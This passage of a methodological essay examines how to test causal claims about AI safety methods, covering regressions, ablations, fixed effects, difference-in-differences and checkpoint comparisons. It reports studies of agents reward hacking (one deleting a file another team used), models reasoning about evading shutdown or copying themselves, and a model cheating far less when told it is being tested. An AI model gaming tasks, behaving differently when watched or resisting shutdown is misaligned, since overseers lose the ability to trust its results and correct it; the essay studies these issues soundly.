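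Other gains that were treated as constant may also vary with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one that found a gain of about 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another that found about 20 times at 10²⁰. Gundlach and colleagues assume a gain of 2 times at every scale. The two studies disagree on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. The article also cites work on data filtering in which the benefit shrinks with compute and eventually disappears. Small experiments would overstate that benefit, so it isn't safe to treat a small-scale result as a lower limit on the gain at larger scales.

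### One innovation, measured both ways

The transformer is the only specific innovation that both studies measured. Ho and colleagues added a term for it to their regression, which covered 103 transformers and 127 other models. In the published version, the estimated gain was 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP (90 percent interval 4.3 to 34.5) and 8.4 at 10²² FLOP.

The experimental figures of 7.9 and 29 both fall inside that interval, so the two designs give roughly similar results at small scale. Their results differ for large models, where the regression's estimate hardly changes but the experimental curves reach several hundred. In the regression equation, the transformer reduces the loss by the same proportion at every size, which made a rapidly growing advantage hard to detect.

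The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, which can affect the regression's estimates because notable models' compute budgets have grown about fourfold a year. Even if nobody had invented anything since the transformer, each year's models would be further ahead of what an LSTM could do with the same compute, simply because they are larger. A regression that assumes a constant benefit would include that growing lead in the effect of the date, so the result would look as if new algorithms had been invented steadily.

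Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The series gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of 2. Both figures are correct, but only the second is relevant to whether developers have found anything new.

More careful modelling of the released models might not have revealed this. Ho and colleagues tried equations whose exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out models about as well as their preferred equation, so their data couldn't show which description was right. Developers had mostly stopped building LSTMs by the time budgets became large, but an experimenter can still train an old design at a new size.

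The ablations also had a gap, because they didn't vary the training data. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that varied it. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained every combination, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. To compare models trained on different text, they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of the loss. From 2019 to 2025, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model recipes a gain of 3.7.

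They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a dataset effect explained 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute gains again don't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44 times, while moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions gave 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. A combination can look nearly additive on one scale and show a large interaction on another, so a researcher who reports that two safety methods don't interact should say which scale they used.

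The annual gain of 1.57-fold is about half the threefold gain from Ho and colleagues' regression. The researchers give several possible reasons for the difference, including that some improvements help only larger models and that the benchmarks differ. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text as well.

### When developers know something the researcher doesn't

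In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) identifies another problem with the regression. Its equation treats all developers in a given year as having the same algorithms, which is false. If developers know how good their algorithms are when they decide how much data to use, the estimates can be biased.

Two developers might train models in the same year, one with algorithms that learn twice as much from each token. If that developer trains on half as much text, both models reach the same loss. A researcher who can't observe the difference in algorithms would conclude that doubling the data achieved nothing. Datasets also grew over the years while losses fell, and a researcher who thinks data doesn't help has to attribute the fall to the passage of time, so the regression overstates algorithmic progress.

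To put this in an equation, Whitfill considers only the data term and takes logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − βb t − βε

The new term ε is the developer's hidden quality, meaning how much better its algorithms are than is typical for the year. The researcher regresses ln L on ln D and t, then divides the coefficient on t by the coefficient on ln D to get b, the rate of progress. Leaving out ε causes omitted-variable bias. With a large enough sample, the estimate of β approaches

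β × (1 + s)

where s is the slope of hidden quality on log dataset size after removing the trend over time. If developers with better algorithms use less data, s is negative, the estimate of β is too small, and b comes out too large. If the developers with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the bias is in the other direction and the regression understates progress. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A leading company may invest in everything at once, or it may see no need for more data when it is already ahead.

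Experiments can check the regression's estimate of β because they vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed. They give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Since b has β in its denominator, Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that the regression overstates progress by a factor of about nine. He adds that the two values could differ for "a great many reasons beyond selection bias", and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

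The caveat is important because selection alone could turn 0.37 into 0.04 only if s were about −0.89. A developer with twice the usual amount of data for its year would then get only about 54 percent as much from each token, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of the extra data. Some of the discrepancy probably arises because Ho and colleagues' preferred equation omits the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove, while the experimental equations include it. If the loss is 3.0 and 1.7 of that is irreducible, a true exponent of 0.37 will look like 0.16. But the coefficient on time shrinks in the same proportion, so their ratio, and therefore the estimated rate of progress, stays the same.

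Whitfill also simulated the problem, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, with the true rate of progress set at 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between hidden quality and log dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies between developers, which he had to assume. Someone who had only the published models could not determine the size or direction of the bias.

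The same could happen with safety if developers do more refusal training on base models that did badly in internal tests. A regression could then make effective training look useless.

In the Epoch AI article, Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different methods and individual examples suggest this. His table lists the original study's estimate, recalculated with updated data, as threefold a year with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64. Compounded over nine years, the lower end is a 38-fold gain and the upper end is more than 10¹⁶-fold, so the figure of 22,000 is too imprecise to contradict the experiments.

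*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the benefit of extra compute only within families of Llama models that share a training recipe, so that differences in algorithms wouldn't distort the estimate. It then attributed the progress among leading models that compute didn't explain to better algorithms and data. The central estimate of that remaining progress was sixfold a year, but the three families gave estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. The method also assumes that gains don't depend on scale.

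### The job-training experiment

Economists have had this argument for four decades. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work, choosing them at random from eligible applicants. Robert LaLonde used this experiment in a 1986 paper, *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, to test the methods economists relied on when they had no experimental data.

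Male participants earned $886 more in 1978 than men in the randomly chosen control group. LaLonde then discarded the control group and compared the same participants with men from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have to. The participants earned $15,578 less than the men in one survey sample. Adjusting for age, schooling and race reduced the gap to $8,067, but participants still appeared to earn less, the opposite of the experimental result. Other samples and adjustments produced very different estimates, and an economist without the experiment would have had no reliable way to choose between them.

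Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba defended non-experimental methods in 1999. They limited the analysis to men with earnings records for two years before the programme, among whom the experimental effect was $1,794. They estimated each man's *propensity score*, the probability that he was a participant given his background and past earnings, and compared participants only with survey members who had similar scores. This excluded most of the survey members, who were nothing like the participants. The estimates ranged from $1,473 to $1,774, close to the experimental figure, though many had standard errors above $1,000. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied in 2005 that the success depended heavily on which men and background variables the analysis included.

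Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu reassessed the data four decades after LaLonde. They found that modern methods give similar answers once the groups overlap enough in their characteristics. They warn that this agreement doesn't make an estimate causal, since all the methods could fail to account for the same confounder. They recommend placebo tests, which apply a method to an outcome the programme couldn't have changed, such as earnings before it began. Any apparent effect on that outcome comes from something other than the programme.

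LaLonde could treat the experiment as the right answer because it randomised the people whose earnings he wanted to explain. The language model experiments can't serve as the same benchmark for the regression, since they used models with under 30 million parameters to study progress that mostly concerns much larger ones. If a regression estimates a large effect for a safety method and an ablation on a small model shows none, the regression may be confounded, or the method may work only in larger models or alongside a training step that the ablation left out. Repeating the ablation at several model sizes, with and without the omitted step, would help to distinguish these explanations.

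## Can released models be compared in a way that removes the confounding?

Comparing released models that share a base model or a training run removes many confounders without the cost of training new models. Economists who can't run an experiment sometimes compare twins for a similar reason, because twins share genes and an upbringing that no survey could fully record. Related language models are available because different developers post-train the same base model, many open base models have an assistant version from the same company, and a few developers publish intermediate checkpoints. These comparisons still require an assumption about the differences that remain between the models.

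### Different post-training on one base model

A regression can use shared ancestry by giving each base model its own term:

safety = aⱼ + b × intervention + error

Here aⱼ is the starting level of all models built on base j. Statisticians call these terms *fixed effects*. To see what they remove, suppose that safety really depends on the intervention T, a pretraining feature F and some other post-training feature G:

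safety = a + b × T + d × F + h × G + error

F is the same for every model built on one base. If we subtract the average of those models from each of them, F drops out:

safety − average = b × (T − average T) + h × (G − average G) + remaining error

Least squares with a term for each base gives the same b as this subtraction. The researcher never has to measure F, or even know that it matters. Neither method removes G, though, because developers who start from the same base can post-train it differently.

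Suppose eight models come from two bases:

| | With the method | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base P | 3 models, average 88 | 1 model, 80 |
| Base Q | 1 model, 68 | 3 models, average 60 |

Across both bases, models with the method average 83 and the others average 65, a gap of 18 points. Among models built on the same base, the gap is 8 points, which is also what the fixed-effects regression estimates. The other 10 points came from the method being more common on the safer base. But if the developers who used the method also trained on more example refusals, and those refusals added 5 points, the method itself added only 3.

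The equation also assumes that b is the same for every base model. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, however, base models responded differently to the same training. A fixed effect doesn't account for this, because it only lets base models start at different levels.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared fine-tuned Qwen models with the models they started from. Some had supervised fine-tuning and others had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that software can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The average change on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4 was −0.019 after RLVR and +0.828 after supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues conclude that checkable rewards are the key to keeping a model safe.

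However, the two groups mostly started from different models. Only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has descendants of both kinds, and other developers made the two fine-tuned ones with their own data. On 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, the results for that family were:

| Model | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% |
| After RLVR | 15.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
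| After supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 50.3% |

The two fine-tuned models differ from each other by 23 points, while OpenThinker and the RLVR model differ by 12. So something other than the type of training must matter a great deal, and the choice of data is an obvious candidate. The average of −0.019 doesn't show that the RLVR model gave more harmful answers than its starting model here but changed little on four smaller sets of prompts.

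Public model-sharing sites have more descendants of a single base model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses nine versions of Llama 3.2 1B and five of Qwen3 1.7B, including some tuned for programming and some whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. The paper doesn't attribute the loss of safety among them to any one recipe, which is sensible because the uploaders chose their own methods and data and don't always document them.

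Some of the loss may also reflect reduced ability. Domingues and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model can look more misaligned just because it has become worse at recalling the correct fact. They flag any model whose capability falls more than 5 points below its base, and a same-base comparison of released models could use the same check.

### Does post-training matter more than size?

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) compared models within families and models that share a base to study what determines a model's safety. They ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine areas, each scored from 0 to 100. They conclude that above about 4 billion parameters, post-training rather than size drives a model's safety profile.

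The evidence on size comes from families whose models reportedly share an architecture and post-training. The average score of the Qwen3.5 models rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then only to 76.3 at 27 billion, which fits a threshold at 4 billion. The Gemma 3 family fits less well, since its average rose 4.3 points from 1 to 4 billion parameters and another 5.1 from 4 to 27 billion.

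Averaging nine areas also hides large changes in opposite directions. From the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to the 4-billion-parameter one, resistance to jailbreaks rose from 62.8 to 98.6, while the score for ordinary harmful requests and similar tests fell from 96.3 to 85.2. The Llama 3 models in the results come from three separate releases, so their post-training may have changed along with their size.

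For the evidence on post-training, Deniz and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B and compared each with two versions from other developers. One version learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the other, called Cogito, used a different form of distillation. The largest difference was between the original Llama model and its R1 version:

| Area | Llama 3.1 8B | R1 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
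| Adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Robustness to unusual writing styles | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 |

The paper's headline result, a drop from 56.9 to 2.6, comes from adversarial robustness tests and has little to do with harmful requests. In these tests, the model labels slightly altered sentences, for instance as positive or negative. Picking labels at random would score far higher than 2.6, so most of the R1 version's answers probably weren't usable labels. Many may have been cut off before they reached a label, because the tests limit each answer to 2,048 tokens and models distilled from R1 write out long reasoning first.

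Another R1-distilled model, built on Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6 on the same tests. If distillation from R1 always destroyed robustness, this model should have lost its robustness too. Either the base model also matters, or the two distillations differed in some way that the term "R1-distilled" doesn't specify.

Deniz and colleagues blame a missing training step, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's corrections. On 50 altered sentences, they compared each version's internal state with that of the original model. For Llama, the similarity was 0.09 for the R1 version and 0.83 for Cogito, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. R1 distillation changed the model more, but testing their explanation would require distilling from R1 both with and without the missing step.

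The other rows of the table are better evidence about safety. A 23-point drop in safety alignment on one base model suggests that post-training can matter a lot, though the limit on answer length could affect this score too. Showing that post-training matters more than size or pretraining would require many base models, each with several kinds of post-training. The study has only two base models with three versions each, which is too few, and it includes no regression that could divide the variation between these causes.

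### A base model and its assistant version

If one company made both the base model and the assistant, differences between developers can't confound the comparison. The comparison is also easy to run, since many companies release such pairs.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared 28 released models on long-range forecasts in a simulated strategy game. The more capable models forecast less accurately, with a correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy. Because capability is related to release date, company and post-training, they added a fixed effect for each company, and the negative relationship remained. Company fixed effects remove the influence of whatever a company does the same way in every release, but not of what it changes between releases.

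They therefore also compared four Llama 3.1 models, the base and assistant versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each model was given the rising part of 100 simulated epidemics and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead, past the point where an intervention reversed the growth. At that distance, the assistant's error was at least ten times the base model's in 41 percent of the epidemics for the smaller pair and 63 percent for the larger pair. On 100 series with steady straight-line growth, the assistant's error never reached ten times the base model's.

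Merrill and colleagues warn against crediting this result to reinforcement learning from human feedback, as many readers might. They write that the contrast also "bundles" instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on output formats. Meta's published description doesn't separate these steps, and Meta released no checkpoints between them. Merrill and colleagues call the intervention only "post-training".

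Likewise, the difference in refusals between a base model and its assistant version includes the effects of everything in post-training. One of these is the effect of learning to answer as an assistant, which is present in any comparison with an untouched base model.

Outsiders who compare a released assistant with its base model also need to check that the assistant was trained directly from that model. In OLMo 2, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, the assistant was trained from the last checkpoint of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and not from the released model labelled "base". Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* and used the correct checkpoint for part of their study.

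### Subtracting the change on control prompts

One way to deal with the bundle is to measure how much post-training changed the model's answers to prompts that the safety method shouldn't affect. Suppose a base model and its assistant version refuse these shares of requests:

| | Base | Assistant | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 30% | 80% | +50 |
| Harmless requests | 5% | 20% | +15 |

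The *difference-in-differences* estimate is the first change minus the second:

(80 − 30) − (20 − 5) = 35

The idea is that learning to answer as an assistant made the model 15 points more likely to refuse anything, and safety training did the rest. This is right only under *parallel trends*, meaning that without safety training, refusals of harmful and harmless requests would have risen by the same number of points. It also requires that safety training left the answers to harmless requests alone. The table fits other explanations just as well:

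| What happened | True effect of safety training on harmful requests | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other training added 15 points to both kinds of request | 35 | 35 |
| Other training added 30 points for harmful requests and 15 for harmless ones | 20 | 35 |
| Safety training caused both changes by itself | 50 | 35 |

The middle row could occur if general training helps a model understand what a request is for. The last row is over-refusal, a known side effect of safety training that makes harmless requests a poor control for refusal methods. Hardly any model refuses arithmetic questions, so they would avoid that problem, but they also wouldn't measure a general tendency to refuse.

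Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale used to measure them. In this example, refusals of harmless requests quadrupled while refusals of harmful ones rose by a factor of 2.7, so the estimate has the opposite sign when changes are measured as ratios.

Merrill and colleagues' straight-line series work like control prompts. The assistants did about as well on them as the base models, so post-training hadn't made the models worse at continuing lists of numbers in general.

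Prompt formatting can distort before-and-after comparisons in another way. An assistant normally receives its prompt inside a *chat template*, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model normally receives plain text. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured how much this matters for a model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. The study used base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and compared three measures of change:

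naive change = assistant with template − base with plain text

matched change = assistant with template − base with template

difference-in-differences = matched change on harmful prompts − average matched change on harmless prompts

Nakamura counted how many independent directions it takes to describe 95 percent of the change on harmful prompts. Matching the template cut that number from about 46 to 12 for Llama, from 34 to 17 for Gemma and from 34 to 16 for Qwen. Comparing without matching the template therefore overstated the complexity of the change by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

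Matching alone didn't isolate the part of the change that concerned safety. Earlier researchers had identified a "refusal direction" in the activations, and removing it stops a model from refusing. The main direction of the matched change had a similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 to the refusal direction. Subtracting the change on harmless prompts raised the similarity to 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen.

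Some of that improvement follows from how the measures are defined. The refusal direction is the assistant's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The difference-in-differences measure, averaged over the prompts, is that direction minus the same quantity for the base model, so the two should look alike. The formatting result doesn't have this circularity and is more useful for comparing a base model with an assistant.

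Nakamura studied activations rather than safety scores, but the same mistake is easy to make with refusals. Giving both models the chat template puts the base model in a format it wasn't trained on, while giving both plain text puts the assistant at a disadvantage. Merrill and colleagues used plain lists of numbers for all four Llama models because base models don't reliably follow a template, so their result may not hold when someone asks an assistant for a forecast in the normal way. A careful researcher would try both formats and report whether the answer changes.

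### Measuring one stage at a time

Some open releases include a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In Tülu 3, a published recipe with released models, the stages are supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Ai2's OLMo models use similar stages and include many checkpoints from within those stages. These checkpoints let outsiders test a model before and after each stage, which is impossible with Llama.

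*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) compared 16 checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on 76 tasks designed to reveal whether a model reasons about things such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judged the answers.

| Checkpoint | Answers with such reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
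| After DPO | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that the later stages made the model safer, and would miss a rise of 21 points followed by a fall of 34. The measured effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when the developer stopped, and would have looked harmful at step 200.

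The overall fall is probably real for these tasks. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, such reasoning disappeared from 13 answers and appeared in 3 others. If both changes were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. The peak is less certain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of answers at step 200, little better than a coin toss, compared with 88 percent for the final model.

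The test also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model trained to reason at length. If later checkpoints wrote longer reasoning, some of their answers may have hit the limit before including anything the judge would count. Rerunning the test with a higher limit would show whether this happened, and it would require no training.

Each training stage still changes many things at once. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the contents of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. About 111,000 of the 939,344 examples (12 percent) come from three safety datasets, and the rest teach other skills, including algebra and programming. The change from the base model to the first checkpoint reflects training on all of these examples.

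Any safety change from the DPO stage can't be attributed to a single cause either. The preference pairs include answers from 20 other models, so some of those models' safety training may carry over. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and did not rate harmlessness separately. None of the sources of pairs is labelled as safety data, but Chang and colleagues note that some pairs reuse safety prompts from the fine-tuning stage.

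The order of the stages also matters. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested the four main checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on a recall task. The base model failed 194 times out of 400, and failures fell to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning seems to account for nearly all of the improvement, but if the effects of the two methods overlap, DPO might have produced much of the same improvement had it come first. The paper warns that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of one kind of training.

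Reversing the order of training stages isn't always possible, even in principle. Some of OLMo 2's preference pairs contain answers from its own fine-tuned checkpoints, so this version of DPO couldn't exist without the fine-tuning stage.

Later checkpoints have also had more training than earlier ones, and a released series has no control model that got the same amount of training on something else. A steady improvement could therefore come from what the model was trained on in a particular stage or from more training of almost any kind. An outsider with enough compute can train the missing control from a published checkpoint, but that would be an ablation rather than a comparison of released models.

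Stage-by-stage measurements still help identify when a property appears. Yahia and colleagues studied social stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose mostly within the first 7 percent of pretraining and changed little after that. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that post-training drives a model's safety profile, although their tests measured which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability, not what an assistant would tell a user.

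Other behaviours change less predictably between training stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced habits that Tülu 3 models picked up from quirks in the fine-tuning data. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which. Knowing when a behaviour appeared is therefore not enough to predict how the next stage will change it.

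The table below orders the designs by how much they hold fixed, from least to most, and includes the within-base ablation for comparison.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What could still explain the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression across released models | Only the features the researcher recorded | Any unrecorded feature that goes along with the method |
| The same, with a term for each developer | Whatever a developer does the same way in every model | Changes from one release to the next |
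| Different developers' post-training of one base model | Architecture and pretraining | Everything else in each developer's post-training |
| A base model and its assistant version | Architecture, pretraining and developer | The rest of post-training, and the prompt format |
| The same, minus the change on control prompts | Also any change that affects both kinds of prompt equally | Changes that would have differed between the prompts anyway |
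| Checkpoints before and after one stage | Everything up to the start of that stage | Other data in the stage, its place in the order, and extra training |
| Within-base ablation | Everything except the intervention | Chance, or a poorly chosen control arm |

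## Why do published safety claims often lack a matched control?

Nobody seems to have counted how many safety papers or release documents include a matched control. The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues assessed the benchmarks, not the experiments that use them. Many controlled safety experiments exist, but a collection of them can't show what share of all safety experiments are controlled.

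A small sample of headline safety claims, about five Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, gives some idea. A company usually releases a new model with an announcement and a *system card*, a longer document that reports the tests it ran before release. Three of the claims come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for each of Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The other two come from *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's page announcing Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

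| Model | Compared with | Headline claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 5 | Earlier Sonnet models | Risk from misalignment is very low, but higher than before |
| Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Misaligned behaviour is low and about the same |
| Opus 5 | Fable 5 | No new worrying alignment properties |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Harmlessness is broadly comparable |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | As good or better on most measures of alignment |

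Every comparison is with another released model. Anthropic doesn't state in these passages whether the two models share a base model, how much compute each one took, or how much the scores vary between seeds. But it only reports the scores and doesn't credit a training method for them. On this evidence, the developer in the opening example, who announces that a particular method made model B safer, is less typical than one might expect.

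These are one company's headline claims, without the long chapters of results behind them, and other companies may do things differently. Some publish less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, found OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" beside Anthropic's (Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*). In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he wrote that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described tests without giving the results, and he found several cases of the same thing in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5. However, OpenAI did publish a matched pair of models in a research paper about a training method, where it needed the control to support its causal claim that safe-completion training works better than refusal training.

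### Which claims need a control

The claim "B is safer than A" compares two finished products, so testing it doesn't require a matched control. It requires asking both models the same questions under the same conditions, enough times to rule out luck in the answers. That is enough for a hospital choosing between two chatbots. If B refuses more harmful requests, the hospital benefits whether the cause was cleaner training data or a lucky random seed.

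"The new method made B safer" is a causal claim, so it needs a control. Other developers need to know whether it's true before they copy the method, as does a regulator considering requiring it. The developer of B also needs to know, because an improvement that came from a lucky seed may disappear in the next model. If the method caused the improvement, the developer should keep using it even if dropping it would save money.

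According to the Opus 5.5 card, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons in long conversations and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A customer who worries about surveillance can act on that. But a researcher can't tell from the scores whether one change to the training caused both shifts, which would mean a trade-off, or whether they have separate causes and a developer could keep the improvement without the declines.

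### What public rankings compare

Public rankings present some models as safer than others. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five tests into one score that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Its stated aim is to help users and decision-makers choose a model.

Because of that aim, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any protections those include, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. Suppose a closed model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and the company's filter stops 15 of the other 20. The product's refusal rate is then 95 percent. An open-weight model that refuses 90 by itself scores 90 percent and ranks lower on this part of the index, although its training made it more likely to refuse.

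This is sensible for the index's purpose, because someone with bad intentions can switch off the filter on a downloaded model but not on a hosted one. But using the score as the outcome in a regression on training methods can give misleading results. Companies that use a given method may also be more likely to run good filters, and the method's estimated effect would then include the effect of the filters.

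Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a set of rankings on the same day. One of them led to reports that the newest models cheat less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes a shortcut that gets a good result on paper without properly doing the job. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some of the results were:

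| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Opus 5's result is far outside it, so the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is probably real on this test. Gemini 4 Neon's result is only just outside it and has its own uncertainty, so the gap between the best Google model and the Anthropic models could be due to chance. This analysis doesn't account for variation in training.

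The ranking also doesn't show why the scores improved. Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5, and Anthropic may have changed the data, the rewards, the amount of reinforcement learning or all three. Press coverage can easily overlook this. Cawley (2026) fairly summarized the scores in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reporting that the newest models are far less likely to cheat, but the article's description includes the question of whether this is "the end of reward hacking". Answering that means predicting how future models will behave, which requires some idea of why cheating fell.

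Even the simple claim that a newer model cheats less can be wrong if the newer model is better at noticing tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. In some runs, an extra line at the top of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

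| | Without the line | With the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 cheats | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 cheats | 34% | 7% |
| Lead of the newer model | 23 points | 46 points |

One sentence in the prompt doubles the apparent progress. If Fable 5.2 also recognises some tests without being told, even 23 points may be too high an estimate for ordinary work. The experiment took a couple of days, the table comes from one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They're still a reason to be cautious about any cheating benchmark. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen.

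Benchmarks can also give different results for the same pair of models. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent.

### Why developers rarely publish the control

Cost is a good reason to omit a matched control when the method changes the pretraining of a leading model. It is a weaker reason for post-training methods, although long reinforcement learning runs on a large model are also expensive. A company could always publish a comparison on a smaller model.

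Anthropic already trains something close to a control for other reasons. To find out how well Opus 5.5 could plan a covert influence operation, it tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, since the normal model's refusals would hide what it can do. The card's summary compares this variant with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Training the variant was the expensive part, and that is already done. Running the ordinary safety tests on both the variant and Opus 5.5 would give a rough estimate of what the missing safety training contributes. The estimate would cover only the combined effect of that training, and its accuracy would depend on how closely the two versions match in everything else.

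Developers probably compare versions internally when they choose a training recipe, so a control that is missing from a system card may exist in a company's records. It might stay unpublished for several reasons.

The obvious reason is secrecy. To publish a useful ablation, a company has to describe what it changed, and it usually won't do that for its leading models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Outsiders can't run the ablation themselves because they have no base model or intermediate checkpoint to start from.

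Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, makes a stronger complaint about the launch page for Opus 5.5, that Anthropic compares its new model with its own previous one and nobody outside the company can check the comparison. This is true of tests that only Anthropic can run, but not of all tests. Gray Swan ran the same test on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and got its own figures for both. Outsiders still can't check the reason for the difference between the two models.

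Another reason is the speed of releases. By Maier's count, Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 after 42 days, and Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 after 60. A careful ablation with several seeds per arm might not finish until after the company has replaced the model.

*Safeguards outside the model* can also affect safety results. Anthropic reports in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message, largely fixed the problem. The model would therefore look safer when tested with the new prompt than without it, even though its training was the same. A comparison between two models with different prompts mixes the effects of the prompts with those of training. Anthropic avoids this in one place in the Opus 5.5 card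 by running its agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

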